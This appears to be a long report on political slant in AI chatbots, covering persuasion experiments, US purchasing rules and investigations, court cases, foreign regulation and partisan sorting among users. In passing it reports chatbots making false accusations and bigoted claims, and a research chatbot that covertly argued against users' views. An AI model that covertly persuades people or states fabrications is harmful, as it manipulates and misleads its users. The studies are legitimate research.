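The effect of years of attacks is harder to predict. Most participants who saw no warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, and the warnings came from researchers, not from a party leader whom participants admired. Earlier research on political information is mixed. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite studies in which policy arguments persuaded people just as much when their own party's leaders disagreed. They also cite an experiment on the Affordable Care Act in which evidence had half the effect when the researcher first reminded people of their party loyalties and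 then presented it in uncivil language. Even if a chatbot stays polite, other people can still remind its users of their party loyalties.

### Discounting is not the same as backlash

Participants in all these experiments were paid, and most of the experiments lasted less than half an hour. Participants' friends couldn't see them change their minds about rent control, so they risked little socially by agreeing with a chatbot. A longer experiment comes closer to everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, some of them used a version that looked for natural chances to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

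The covert arguments moved opinions by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, partly because the subject never came up for four in ten of these users. Another group used an ordinary version for the eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against them. Like the believer in the worked example, they moved towards the chatbot's position, by 0.49 points, but thought less of the chatbot. They rated it as far more biased than people who had chatted about autumn rated theirs. They were right, since the researchers had told it to argue one side of a question that is largely about values.

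The covert version also annoyed people a little. Its users rated it about 0.12 points more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and were about 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. They sent roughly as many messages as before, but Velez and colleagues were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, and unpaid users might have left.

None of these studies measured anger at the chatbot or counted how many people complained to the company, posted the answer online or supported a law against biased AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest, finding that people who read about Altman were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again and less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy. But ChatGPT contradicted everyone, whether or not they had seen a warning. The accusation of bias caused the difference, so the experiment doesn't show how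 people react to the contradiction itself.

Testing that requires comparing a chatbot that contradicts people with one that agrees with them. Experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came close to this by having a model argue for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against it with others. In the first experiment, people found the model that argued against the theory less collaborative but rated the two versions as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, though by less when the model argued against the theory. However, these participants had been undecided, so neither answer threatened a belief they were committed to. The same comparison with committed partisans, followed by a chance to complain or cancel a subscription, would be a much better test of backlash.

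Even that test would need a very large sample, because a handful of people can start a public controversy. If one person in a thousand is angry enough to post a chatbot's answer online, an experiment with 2,144 participants will include about two of them, and they will barely affect the average.

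## Laws, purchasing rules and investigations aimed at slanted AI

Depending on the country, officials who think a chatbot is slanted can refuse to buy it, demand its developer's internal records, sue, or block its answers. The US government has relied mainly on its power as a buyer.

### From an executive order to a contract clause

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order, which cited AI images that altered the Founding Fathers, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

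The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

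That last exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its judgements, for example by publishing the system prompt, so the order targets hidden slant more than slant in general.

An executive order binds agencies, not companies, and someone still had to write the contract terms. On 11 December 2025 Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent agencies memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told them to request four things from every vendor:

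- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for system prompts, the results of political bias tests, and details of any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Where practical, it should not demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its answers). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

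Vought exempted national security systems, free open-source models and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. Agencies must amend existing contracts before extending them, and sooner only "to the extent practicable". *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that image generators are covered only loosely, even though the order's best-known example was a set of images. The memorandum doesn't ban any particular model, but a vendor that fails to meet a requirement the agency has labelled "material" could lose the contract or face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act.

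The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, then drafted standard contract wording. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order in some ways. It left out the order's exception for judgements that users can see, and let the government test models at any time with questions it didn't have to disclose. It also barred models from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, a rule that had little to do with slant.

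GSA revised the draft in June and issued the clause at the end of September, after two rounds of public comment. The issued clause no longer included the neutrality rule, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Document | Truthfulness | Neutrality | If the vendor falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Model must be truthful | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as DEI" | Vendor pays for removing the model |
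| M-26-04, December 2025 | The same | The same, without naming DEI | Agency can end the contract |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | DEI named again; no exception for visible judgements | Suspension; vendor pays for removal |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to ensure it | No rule, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

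The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule, its catalogue of standing contracts, in November. Agencies can use it while GSA makes a formal rule, which takes longer.

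### No model rejected for its slant

No agency has publicly refused or ended a contract because it found a model's answers slanted, though Grok was an obvious test. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) says that a coalition including her own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told OMB that Grok violated the order. The coalition cited outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

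Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model "are pretty harsh". But by March 2026 the administration had taken no action against Grok and was expanding its use. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, three months before the memorandum, so the contract could run until about March 2027 without the new terms.

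xAI charged each agency 42 cents. If GSA's cap applied to an order of that size, xAI would owe at most about ten cents for the model's removal. The real penalty would be losing federal employees as users, along with the prestige of supplying the government.

### The cases for and against the purchasing rules

A civil servant might use a chatbot to summarise public comments on a gun regulation or draft a letter about benefits. Supporters of both parties pay for that work and can't choose a different government to do it, so it is reasonable to require that the tool not favour either party. The order also doesn't restrict products for the private market. Raters from both parties saw most companies' models as left-leaning on questions of value, so the administration was responding to a real problem.

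The administration's choice of example is harder to defend. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The order calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and gives no example of a slant to the right, although Grok had praised Hitler two weeks before Trump signed it. Officials worried about their jobs can infer that they should look for a slant to the left. Vought's memorandum was more neutral, and according to Axios it resembled the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts.

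Critics also object that the terms are vague. In August EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations in urging GSA to drop the principles from its June draft. They argued that no one had explained how to implement or measure "objectivity". A government with its own secret benchmark could therefore fail almost any model, and developers might change their models to suit whichever administration was in power.

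Hickok has nearly the opposite worry, that the memorandum relies on test scores and documents that vendors produce themselves, and that users' complaints usually go to the vendor, which can ignore them. Hickok is right to object to companies assessing their own products, but goes too far in writing that language models have "no mechanism" for determining what is factual. Many models now look up sources, and testers can compare their answers with established facts.

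An independent tester could largely answer both objections by publishing its method and sample questions. It would have to keep some questions secret, because a vendor that had seen them all could train its model to pass.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that also objected to the June draft. The objections extended to the treatment of open-source AI. When GSA dropped most of the language about unbiased AI, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman reacted with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the change showed how unworkable the requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the groups that had written with EPIC, warned that an agency could still try to coerce a vendor, but called the result "a better balance".

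### When truth and neutrality conflict

The two principles usually lead to the same conclusion. A developer who trained a model to withhold official crime statistics because they might encourage prejudice would violate both. The principles conflict when officials regard an accurate finding as ideology. The order makes this more likely because its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism.

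Suppose an employee of the Department of Labor asks a chatbot whether American companies treat job applicants with distinctively Black names differently. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. They found that such names lowered the chance of hearing back by about two percentage points, and that a minority of companies accounted for much of the gap. A truthful model should report this. But their 2022 paper is titled *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, and a suspicious official could count the phrase "systemic discrimination" as dogma even if the model used it only to name its source.

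The best answer would give the numbers and add that people disagree about what to call the gap and what to do about it. A vendor worried about losing a contract might prefer an answer that describes the evidence as mixed. That would be false balance, and it might fail a test for accuracy even if it passed one for ideology.

Neither Trump nor Vought said whether truth-seeking or neutrality should take priority when they conflict. Vought suggested in a footnote that truth-seeking probably matters more for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, so agencies can weigh the two principles differently for different jobs. GSA's final clause removes much of the conflict because it requires vendors to pursue accuracy but does not separately require neutrality.

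The government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" could revive the conflict. A tester could fairly object if a chatbot, asked what has warmed the planet, added a call for urgent action, but not if it simply answered "human activity". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports evaluating models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Vendors may never see the benchmark, so they can't rely on it to learn what the phrase covers.

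A purchasing rule can also affect people who never deal with the government. A vendor could give federal agencies a separate version with its own system prompt, much as publishers once printed a separate biology textbook for Texas. But maintaining a separately post-trained model costs more, so a company might make post-training changes for everyone.

### Investigations by attorneys general and Congress

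In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a ranking of presidents. A conservative website had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three put Trump last. Bailey suggested this could be a deceptive business practice and demanded internal records on how the companies shape their chatbots' answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had declined to give a ranking.

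Bailey pointed out that Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and brokered agreements between Israel and several Arab states. Someone else might point to Trump's 2022 dinner with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who denies the Holocaust. The ranking depends on how much weight each of these deserves, so Bailey could hardly prove that any order was false. A better argument would be that a chatbot shouldn't present such a ranking as fact. Bailey left office that September to help run the FBI, without suing over the answers.

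Members of Congress have also mostly used letters. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, but not xAI, for their communications with the Biden administration about AI and "censorship". It was reasonable to investigate whether officials had secretly pressed companies to change their models, but Jordan asked only about the previous president's officials.

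A complaint from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a firmer basis. In October 2025 she told Google that its Gemma model had generated a false sexual misconduct accusation against her, with links that didn't support it. Google removed Gemma from a website where people could try it, saying that it had meant the model for developers. Blackburn was right that the accusation was false, but one false story can't establish the pattern of bias against conservatives that she also saw. In 2023 an Australian mayor had found ChatGPT falsely stating that he had gone to prison for bribery in a scandal he had helped to expose.

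Democrats have concentrated on Grok. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon about giving xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, citing Grok's antisemitic posts and unreliable answers. Each party has tended to investigate the models its voters already distrust.

### Can a changed answer be consumer fraud?

Bailey's theory has a federal counterpart. In December 2025, on the day Vought issued his memorandum, Trump signed another order, this one against state AI laws. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". The idea is that a company deceives its customers when it changes a true answer, so a state that requires the change is requiring deception.

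The order's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, in which automated systems treat protected groups unfairly. Suppose a bank's model predicts which applicants will repay a loan and approves 60% of one group and 45% of another. If the bank adjusts the model to narrow the gap and comply with the law, the administration would say the state has made the model produce false results.

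This argument is strongest when the adjustment changes a factual statement. Reporting a 5% risk of default as 3% to satisfy a regulator would mislead anyone who relied on the figure. But a decision to approve a loan is neither true nor false, and a bank could change how much risk it accepts without changing the predictions. The original prediction may also be wrong, for instance if the bank trained the model on records from a time when it treated one group unfairly.

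The FTC's own test makes the theory harder to apply. Under its long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that affects their choices. A company that openly adjusts its model hasn't obviously misled anyone. The FTC Act also doesn't expressly override state law, and an FTC policy statement wouldn't bind the courts.

Ordinary consumer law may already apply when a company secretly breaks a specific promise. If a developer advertised a chatbot as politically neutral while training it to favour one party, customers could argue that they didn't get what they paid for. The same reasoning would cover xAI, which has marketed Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and changed an answer overnight after Musk disliked it. A vague slogan is usually not enough for a fraud case, though.

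### What the US Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say, and two Supreme Court decisions from 2024 show roughly where the limits are.

*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how social media platforms remove or rank posts. Supporters of the laws said the platforms were suppressing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered, so it didn't finally strike down either law. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that selecting and arranging posts is expression, and that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law requiring every chatbot to treat the political parties equally would have the same aim.

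It isn't certain that *Moody* protects chatbots. Platforms choose among posts that people wrote, whereas no person at OpenAI reads or approves a particular ChatGPT answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI is still making an expressive choice. The argument for protection is stronger where developers have deliberately shaped the answers, as Anthropic does when it trains Claude to discuss politics even-handedly, so the features politicians complain about most may also be the best protected.

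*NRA v. Vullo*, the gun group's case against a New York regulator, concerned informal pressure. The regulator, Maria Vullo, had allegedly told insurers that she would be less interested in pursuing their other violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. Under the ruling, officials may criticise and persuade, but may not use threats to suppress speech. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo couldn't be made to pay damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted, so a company can win on the legal principle without being compensated for its losses.

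Courts are less likely to treat a legislator's letter as a threat than a regulator's. In 2021 Elizabeth Warren publicly urged Amazon to stop promoting a book that contained false claims about Covid-19 and vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who wrote the foreword, sued along with the book's authors. In 2023 a federal appeals court declined to intervene, partly because a single senator had no power to punish Amazon. By that reasoning, Bailey's letters were more coercive than Warren's, since an attorney general can sue.

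A government has more freedom when it buys AI systems than when it regulates them. It can require a chatbot that takes no side on abortion when a federal employee asks about it, but it cannot use the contract to control what the vendor says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could decide which anti-AIDS programmes to fund, but could not make American charities adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive the money. By analogy, an agency would have a weaker legal case for dictating the answers of a company's public chatbot than those of the model it buys.

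Contractors also have some protection from retaliation. In the leading case, from 1996, a Kansas rubbish collector lost his contract after criticising his county's commissioners. The court held that the First Amendment can protect such contractors, much as it protects public employees.

Anthropic's dispute over the military's use of Claude has tested this rule. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, arguing that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures in March. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) took her decision as confirmation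 that the company posed no such risk.

On 27 August the California court made its ruling permanent. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that the court found the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge saw the Pentagon's action as retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract talks and saw no credible threat behind it.

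A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion in a related case about the Pentagon's exclusion order. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the court's reasoning. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted the first two points but rejected the claim that speech was the cause. He reasoned that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, yet the Pentagon had awarded it a $200 million contract and kept negotiating after its chief executive published a long essay on AI weapons. Officials acted only when the company refused a contract term.

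The vote was two to one, and the dissenting judge thought the law didn't authorise the exclusion. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in late November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

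The distinction Katsas drew would matter in a case about slanted answers, though neither court was deciding one. A company could lawfully lose a contract for refusing a clause on accuracy, but it would have a much better claim if it accepted the clause and then lost the contract because its model had contradicted the president. It would have to prove that this was the reason, which is difficult when officials can suspend a model at any time after tests they needn't disclose. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

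### China, India and Turkey

China regulates chatbots' political answers directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

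Technical guidance from 2024 set numerical thresholds for these rules. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It needs another 500 that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore can't comply by making the model refuse all political questions and has to teach it acceptable answers.

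The Chinese government also wants accuracy. An early draft of its rules required all AI-generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, a retreat similar to GSA's "reasonable efforts". When accuracy conflicts with the party's position, as it does over the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Chinese chatbots typically refuse to answer or repeat the official view.

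A dispute in India began in February 2024 with a screenshot of a user asking Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had called his policies fascist, but it was more evasive when asked the same question about Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer violated India's internet rules and criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini wasn't always reliable on political topics.

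The reply about Modi accurately reported what some critics believe. Still, the complaint about uneven treatment of the three leaders was fair, and a test with matched questions would have detected the difference. The government went much further on 1 March, weeks before a general election, when the technology ministry told platforms to get official permission before offering unreliable or untested AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later, after protests from technology companies and investors, the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead.

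In July 2025, after xAI had loosened Grok's instructions, users got it to produce vulgar insults about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. In response, Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation, and a court blocked access to about 50 of Grok's posts. Grok itself remained available, though some early reports said it had been banned.

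Most of those posts had no factual content to defend, so the case differs from one about an unwelcome statistic. But the law behind it is broader. It makes insulting the president punishable by up to four years in prison, and prosecutors have used it against journalists and ordinary critics. A developer that wants to stay in the Turkish market has a reason to make its chatbot cautious about accurate criticism of Erdoğan as well as abuse.

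American courts would probably reject most of these measures if a US government tried them on private companies. In both India and the United States, officials made broad demands of AI companies and then withdrew the most intrusive ones after the industry objected. Such opposition may restrain governments sooner than a court can.

### What a Democratic Congress could change

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which gives them the committee chairs and subpoena power. Inquiries will probably shift from the Biden administration's dealings with technology companies to those of the current administration. Committees could ask why agencies kept Grok, what GSA's secret benchmark contains, and whether any official has asked a vendor to change an answer. These questions would be useful whichever party asked them, because so little is public about how agencies apply the principles.

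Changing the law would be harder. Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. A sentence in a spending bill has a better chance, since vetoing the bill risks a partial government shutdown. Congress could use it to bar agencies from spending money on ideological tests, or to make them publish their methods. The Dickey Amendment shows that a single sentence can have a large effect, and that a vague one can discourage work it doesn't forbid.

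The purchasing rules could also end without an act of Congress. Vought's memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, GSA can rescind its clause, and a later president can revoke the order. A Democratic successor could instead keep the rules and change what they target. The clause now lets the government test a model for whatever "other factors" it chooses, and its wording doesn't limit those factors to one party's concerns.

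## Whether users split between partisan models

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics can switch to another, as readers have long done with newspapers. If enough people do this, the result is partisan sorting, in which supporters of different parties use different sources or models. Sorting harms shared knowledge mainly when the models also give conflicting answers about facts, so it does little harm on a topic like vaccines if both groups' chatbots give the same answer.

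### What economists predict for newspapers

In *The Market for News* (2005), the economists Mullainathan and Shleifer modelled readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed. In one of their examples, official figures show that unemployment has risen from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper could run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and another "Turnaround in Sight", each quoting a different expert, without either printing anything false.

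A reader's satisfaction with a newspaper in this model is

satisfaction = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of having a newspaper at all, P is its price, b is the reader's belief and n is the news as printed. The slant, s, is the gap between the printed news and the facts. The number φ measures how much the reader dislikes contradiction, and χ measures how much they dislike slant, which makes it harder to work out what happened.

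Suppose a score of 1 means a booming economy, −1 means a collapsing one, and the facts point to 0. A reader believes the score is 1, and both χ and φ equal 1.

| Printed score | Loss from slant | Loss from contradiction | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This reader is happiest with 0.5. If everyone shares the reader's belief, a newspaper with no competitors will print 0.5, and so will two competing newspapers, so competition lowers the price but doesn't change the slant.

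If readers' beliefs are instead spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single newspaper takes the middle position, 0. Two competing newspapers choose −0.75 and 0.75, though even the most extreme readers would prefer −0.5 and 0.5. The newspapers move that far apart because similar ones have to undercut each other's prices, while very different ones can charge more. Someone who read both would still get all the facts, since each newspaper slants only by leaving things out and prints what the other omits.

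Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that newspapers may slant their reports even if readers want only the truth. Readers can't directly tell which newspapers are well informed, so they put more trust in those whose reports fit what they already think. A newspaper that wants to seem reliable therefore has a reason to tell readers what they expect. This incentive weakens when readers later learn what happened, so Gentzkow and Shapiro expect less slant in coverage of sport and the weather than in coverage of foreign wars or the effects of tax policy.

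In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the believer was 90% sure that violent crime had risen and thought there was a 70% chance that the chatbot was reliable. The same calculation shows how much the believer would trust the chatbot after it agrees or disagrees with that belief.

| Chatbot's answer | Trust straight after the answer | Trust once the believer learns that crime did not rise |
|---|---|---|
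| Crime rose | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Crime did not rise | 0.27 | 0.71 |

A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief gains trust until the user learns the facts. After that, it would have earned more trust by giving the accurate answer.

### How chatbots differ from newspapers

Some of these assumptions fit chatbots badly. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers slant their coverage in different directions so that they can charge more, but most people use chatbots for free. Without that motive, a company in the model would do better to adopt a slant closer to its competitor's and take some of that competitor's users.

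Training a leading model also costs so much that its developer needs customers from both parties and many countries. A small company can launch a partisan chatbot for much less by adding its own instructions and choice of sources to someone else's model, but the chatbot keeps much of what that model learned.

People buy newspapers largely for news, but many chatbot users never ask about politics. Someone who mainly wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to choose a worse model for its political slant. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, about 47% of those aged 30 to 49 and 65% of those over 65 said they never used chatbots to get information about politics. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 17% of people planning to vote Republican and 15% of those planning to vote Democratic were likely to use one for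 information about the midterms.

The columnist Hanania (2026) makes this argument with two American products. In 2021, conservative influencers promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone", a rebranded Chinese phone that normally sold for $119. Mammoth Nation, a right-wing alternative to Amazon, has attracted few customers because Republicans also want fast delivery. Hanania adds that people who want to believe something also want to think they are being told the truth, so a chatbot that openly promised to agree with them would be hard to sell.

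The comparison works for shopping but less well for television, where Fox News has a large audience. Viewers can choose a channel for its politics without giving up anything else, and a partisan chatbot could attract people in the same way if it matched its competitors in everything else.

Users find out quickly when a chatbot's code fails to run, but they may never learn whether it was right about a tax cut. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning, developers therefore have a stronger incentive to be accurate about code than about politics. Hanania expects trust earned on everyday tasks to carry over to political questions. That would help users accept unwelcome answers, but it would also make them more likely to believe the chatbot's mistakes.

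The biggest difference from newspapers is that a chatbot can write a different answer for each user. Mullainathan and Shleifer briefly consider one owner with two newspapers. With no competitor to avoid, this owner wouldn't go to extremes, but would still give each group of readers the slant it likes. A chatbot that remembers its users could do that for millions of people through a single product.

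### Grok and Perplexity on X

The clearest sign that users are sorting by party comes from X, where Republicans more often ask Grok to check posts, while Democrats prefer the bot from Perplexity, an AI search company. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found a large difference in both directions in 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests made between February and September 2025.

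X's overall audience can't explain this difference, because both bots answer on the same site. But tagging a bot on X is public, so a Democrat who avoids Grok there may be showing other users what they think of Musk, and might care less about which bot they use in private.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots' verdicts with each other and, for 100 posts, with those of human fact-checkers.

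| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated a claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, the bots differed less sharply. A sample of 100 posts is too small to tell which bot was more accurate. In the sample of 188 posts that Wack and Warren cite, Grok did almost as well as the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through xAI's developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

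Agreement between models is a weak test of accuracy because both can make the same mistake. Wack and Warren give this warning about their own comparison, in which Perplexity rated 600 posts that users had asked Grok about. Perplexity disagreed with Grok more often when Grok had rated a post false than when it had rated one true.

Although Republicans tended to prefer Grok, both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Users from both parties also asked about those posts more often. According to Hanania, Republicans asked about other Republicans' posts about twice as often as about Democrats' posts. Like the earlier Community Notes figures, these depend on which posts users choose to question, but they show that the bots' users had split by party without a matching split in the bots' verdicts.

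Renault and colleagues then showed fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in an experiment. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently. Naming Perplexity caused no such split. Like the warnings about Sam Altman, the name showed whose product had judged the claim but gave no information about the claim itself.

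Grok may also be displacing Community Notes, which need support from people who usually disagree. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reports on an analysis of the programme by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou. In the three months after Grok's launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than expected from the earlier trend, though other changes at X could have contributed. If the effect is real, users are replacing these notes with faster checks from a company that many Democrats distrust.

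Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies on X had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. In the random sample that Bobek and colleagues studied, 76.8% of users appeared only once. The true share of one-time users must be lower, because a random sample misses many repeat requests. Even so, most people who tag Grok seem to do it only occasionally, so tagging is probably a poor guide to which chatbot they rely on.

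### Which chatbots each party uses

Among Americans as a whole, the most widely used chatbots are ones that neither party has claimed as its own. Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 adults in early March which AI services they had used in the past week. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports which Americans said in February that they ever used each chatbot.

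| Chatbot | Used in the past week (Ipsos) | Ever use (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini | 21% | 24% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 11% | 17% |
| Meta AI | 8% | 14% |
| Grok | 5% | 8% |
| Claude | 3% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 2% | not listed |

Figures by party are harder to find. EMI Research Solutions, a market research firm, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. Its respondents seem to use AI more than the general public, so the small gap between the parties is more informative than the percentages. The gap suggests that years of complaints about "woke AI" haven't driven Republicans away from the best-known chatbot.

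Ipsos's figure for Grok also puts an upper limit on the share of Republicans who could have moved to it. If about 45% of adults are Republicans or lean that way, and every weekly Grok user were one of them, about 11% of that group would use it each week. The real share must be lower, because some Democrats and independents use Grok too.

Ipsos conducted this survey days after OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. ChatGPT's 31% amounts to more than 80 million American adults, while QuitGPT's organisers counted about a million participants. Some people did leave ChatGPT, but too few to divide the market along party lines.

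Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, used Gallup surveys of more than 17,000 people to look for a partisan gap in AI use at work. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used AI at least weekly in their jobs, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. The gap had been smaller in 2024. Bloom and Makridis considered whether distrust of left-leaning chatbots might be discouraging Republicans from using AI.

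The gap disappeared when Bloom and Makridis compared people with similar education, industries and occupations. In their data, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree, and graduates more often have jobs in which AI is useful. Employers often choose which AI tools their staff use, so these results are weak evidence of which chatbot people would pick for themselves. But they give no sign that Republicans avoid AI because of its politics.

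### Products built as alternatives

Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. In 2025 Théo Alves Da Costa, who leads the French nonprofit Data for Good, told Scientific American that Grok 3 made misleading claims about climate change around 10% of the time, which he had not seen in other major models. But Grok was still accurate often enough to annoy many of Musk's supporters.

Gab went further: Wired reported in 2024 that it had instructed Arya to regard climate change as a scam and the 2020 election as rigged. Yet Arya gave many purely left-leaning answers in The Washington Post's test two years later. Gab may have changed the instructions by then, or they may have had little effect on its answers to the Post's questions. Either way, a conservative who chose Arya for its stated principles would often have been disappointed.

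Truth Social, President Trump's social network, began testing a search tool, Truth Search AI, in August 2025. It runs on technology from Perplexity, the company whose bot Democrats prefer on X. Reporters who tried the tool found that it relied heavily on conservative outlets but still answered that the 2020 election had not been stolen and that Americans pay for tariffs. Truth Social had changed the list of sources but not the underlying model. The tool's audience is probably small, since only about 3% of American adults regularly get news on the site.

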